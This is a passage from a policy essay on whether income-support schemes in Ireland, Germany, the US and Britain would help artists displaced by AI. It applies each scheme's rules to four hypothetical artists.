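If a government paid every displaced illustrator what she used to earn, she would still have no say over what developers did with her pictures, and she would still have lost her clients. An illustrator with a commission knows that somebody wants her in particular to draw something, and she has a deadline, an editor to argue with, and readers. Irish recipients told interviewers that the payment made them feel validated, according to Social Justice Ireland's *Basic Income for Artists continues to have a positive impact*. That validation is worth having, but recipients were chosen by lottery from those who qualified, so being selected did not mean that anybody wanted their work in particular.

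Small jobs also teach beginners how to read a brief, price a licence and revise a drawing to suit a client. If those jobs disappear, income support would give beginners time to practise but not the guidance of an art director, and in twenty years there may be few people left who can teach the work.

This loss is easy to exaggerate, because commercial artists wouldn't always choose to make commercial art. An illustrator who has drawn cereal boxes for ten years might be delighted to take €325 a week and paint what she likes. In the New York study, artists with more money moved towards the work they preferred, and some commercial artists would surely do the same. They would lose little besides income if the trade ended. But a secure payment also risks attracting new people to a trade with fewer and fewer customers. Sanders and Piggott think that Ireland's scheme may lead more people to become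 artists, which they say could be desirable, but it would be less so for those new artists once their payments ended after three years.

### Where the four artists would qualify

None of the four lives in Ireland, France or Germany, but each can be tried against the rules there.

The graduate would just miss Ireland's scheme. It reserves up to 100 places for beginners, but only for those who graduated in 2024 or 2025, and he finished in 2026. If the next round has a similar two-year window, he'll be too late for that one. Germany would treat him better, with half-price insurance and three years to start earning. Wage insurance wouldn't help him, because he has no earlier wage to measure a loss against.

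Ireland's pilot would have excluded the stock photographer because it accepted photography only as fine art. Her downloads earn $300 to $990 a year, which is too little to qualify her for Germany's insurance. General support would suit her better because it would count all her income, not just what she makes from stock pictures.

If a studio laid off a concept artist earning $102,030, he could not turn to Trade Adjustment Assistance, which has closed and never covered job losses caused by AI. Reviving its wage insurance on the old terms would hardly help. If he were over 50 and took a job at $45,000, he would lose about $114,000 in pay over two years, and the insurance would replace only $10,000 of it. He would need a program with a much higher cap, which voters might not want to fund for someone who had earned that much.

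The freelance illustrator fits Ireland's rules best because her contracts and published covers can prove that she is a professional. The scheme pays €325 a week, or about £14,500 a year, which is several times what a typical British illustrator reports losing to AI. With 2,000 places for 10,000 applicants, she would have roughly a one-in-five chance of getting one. In Britain she can claim Universal Credit, but officials will assume that she earns £23,000 a year even if she earns less.
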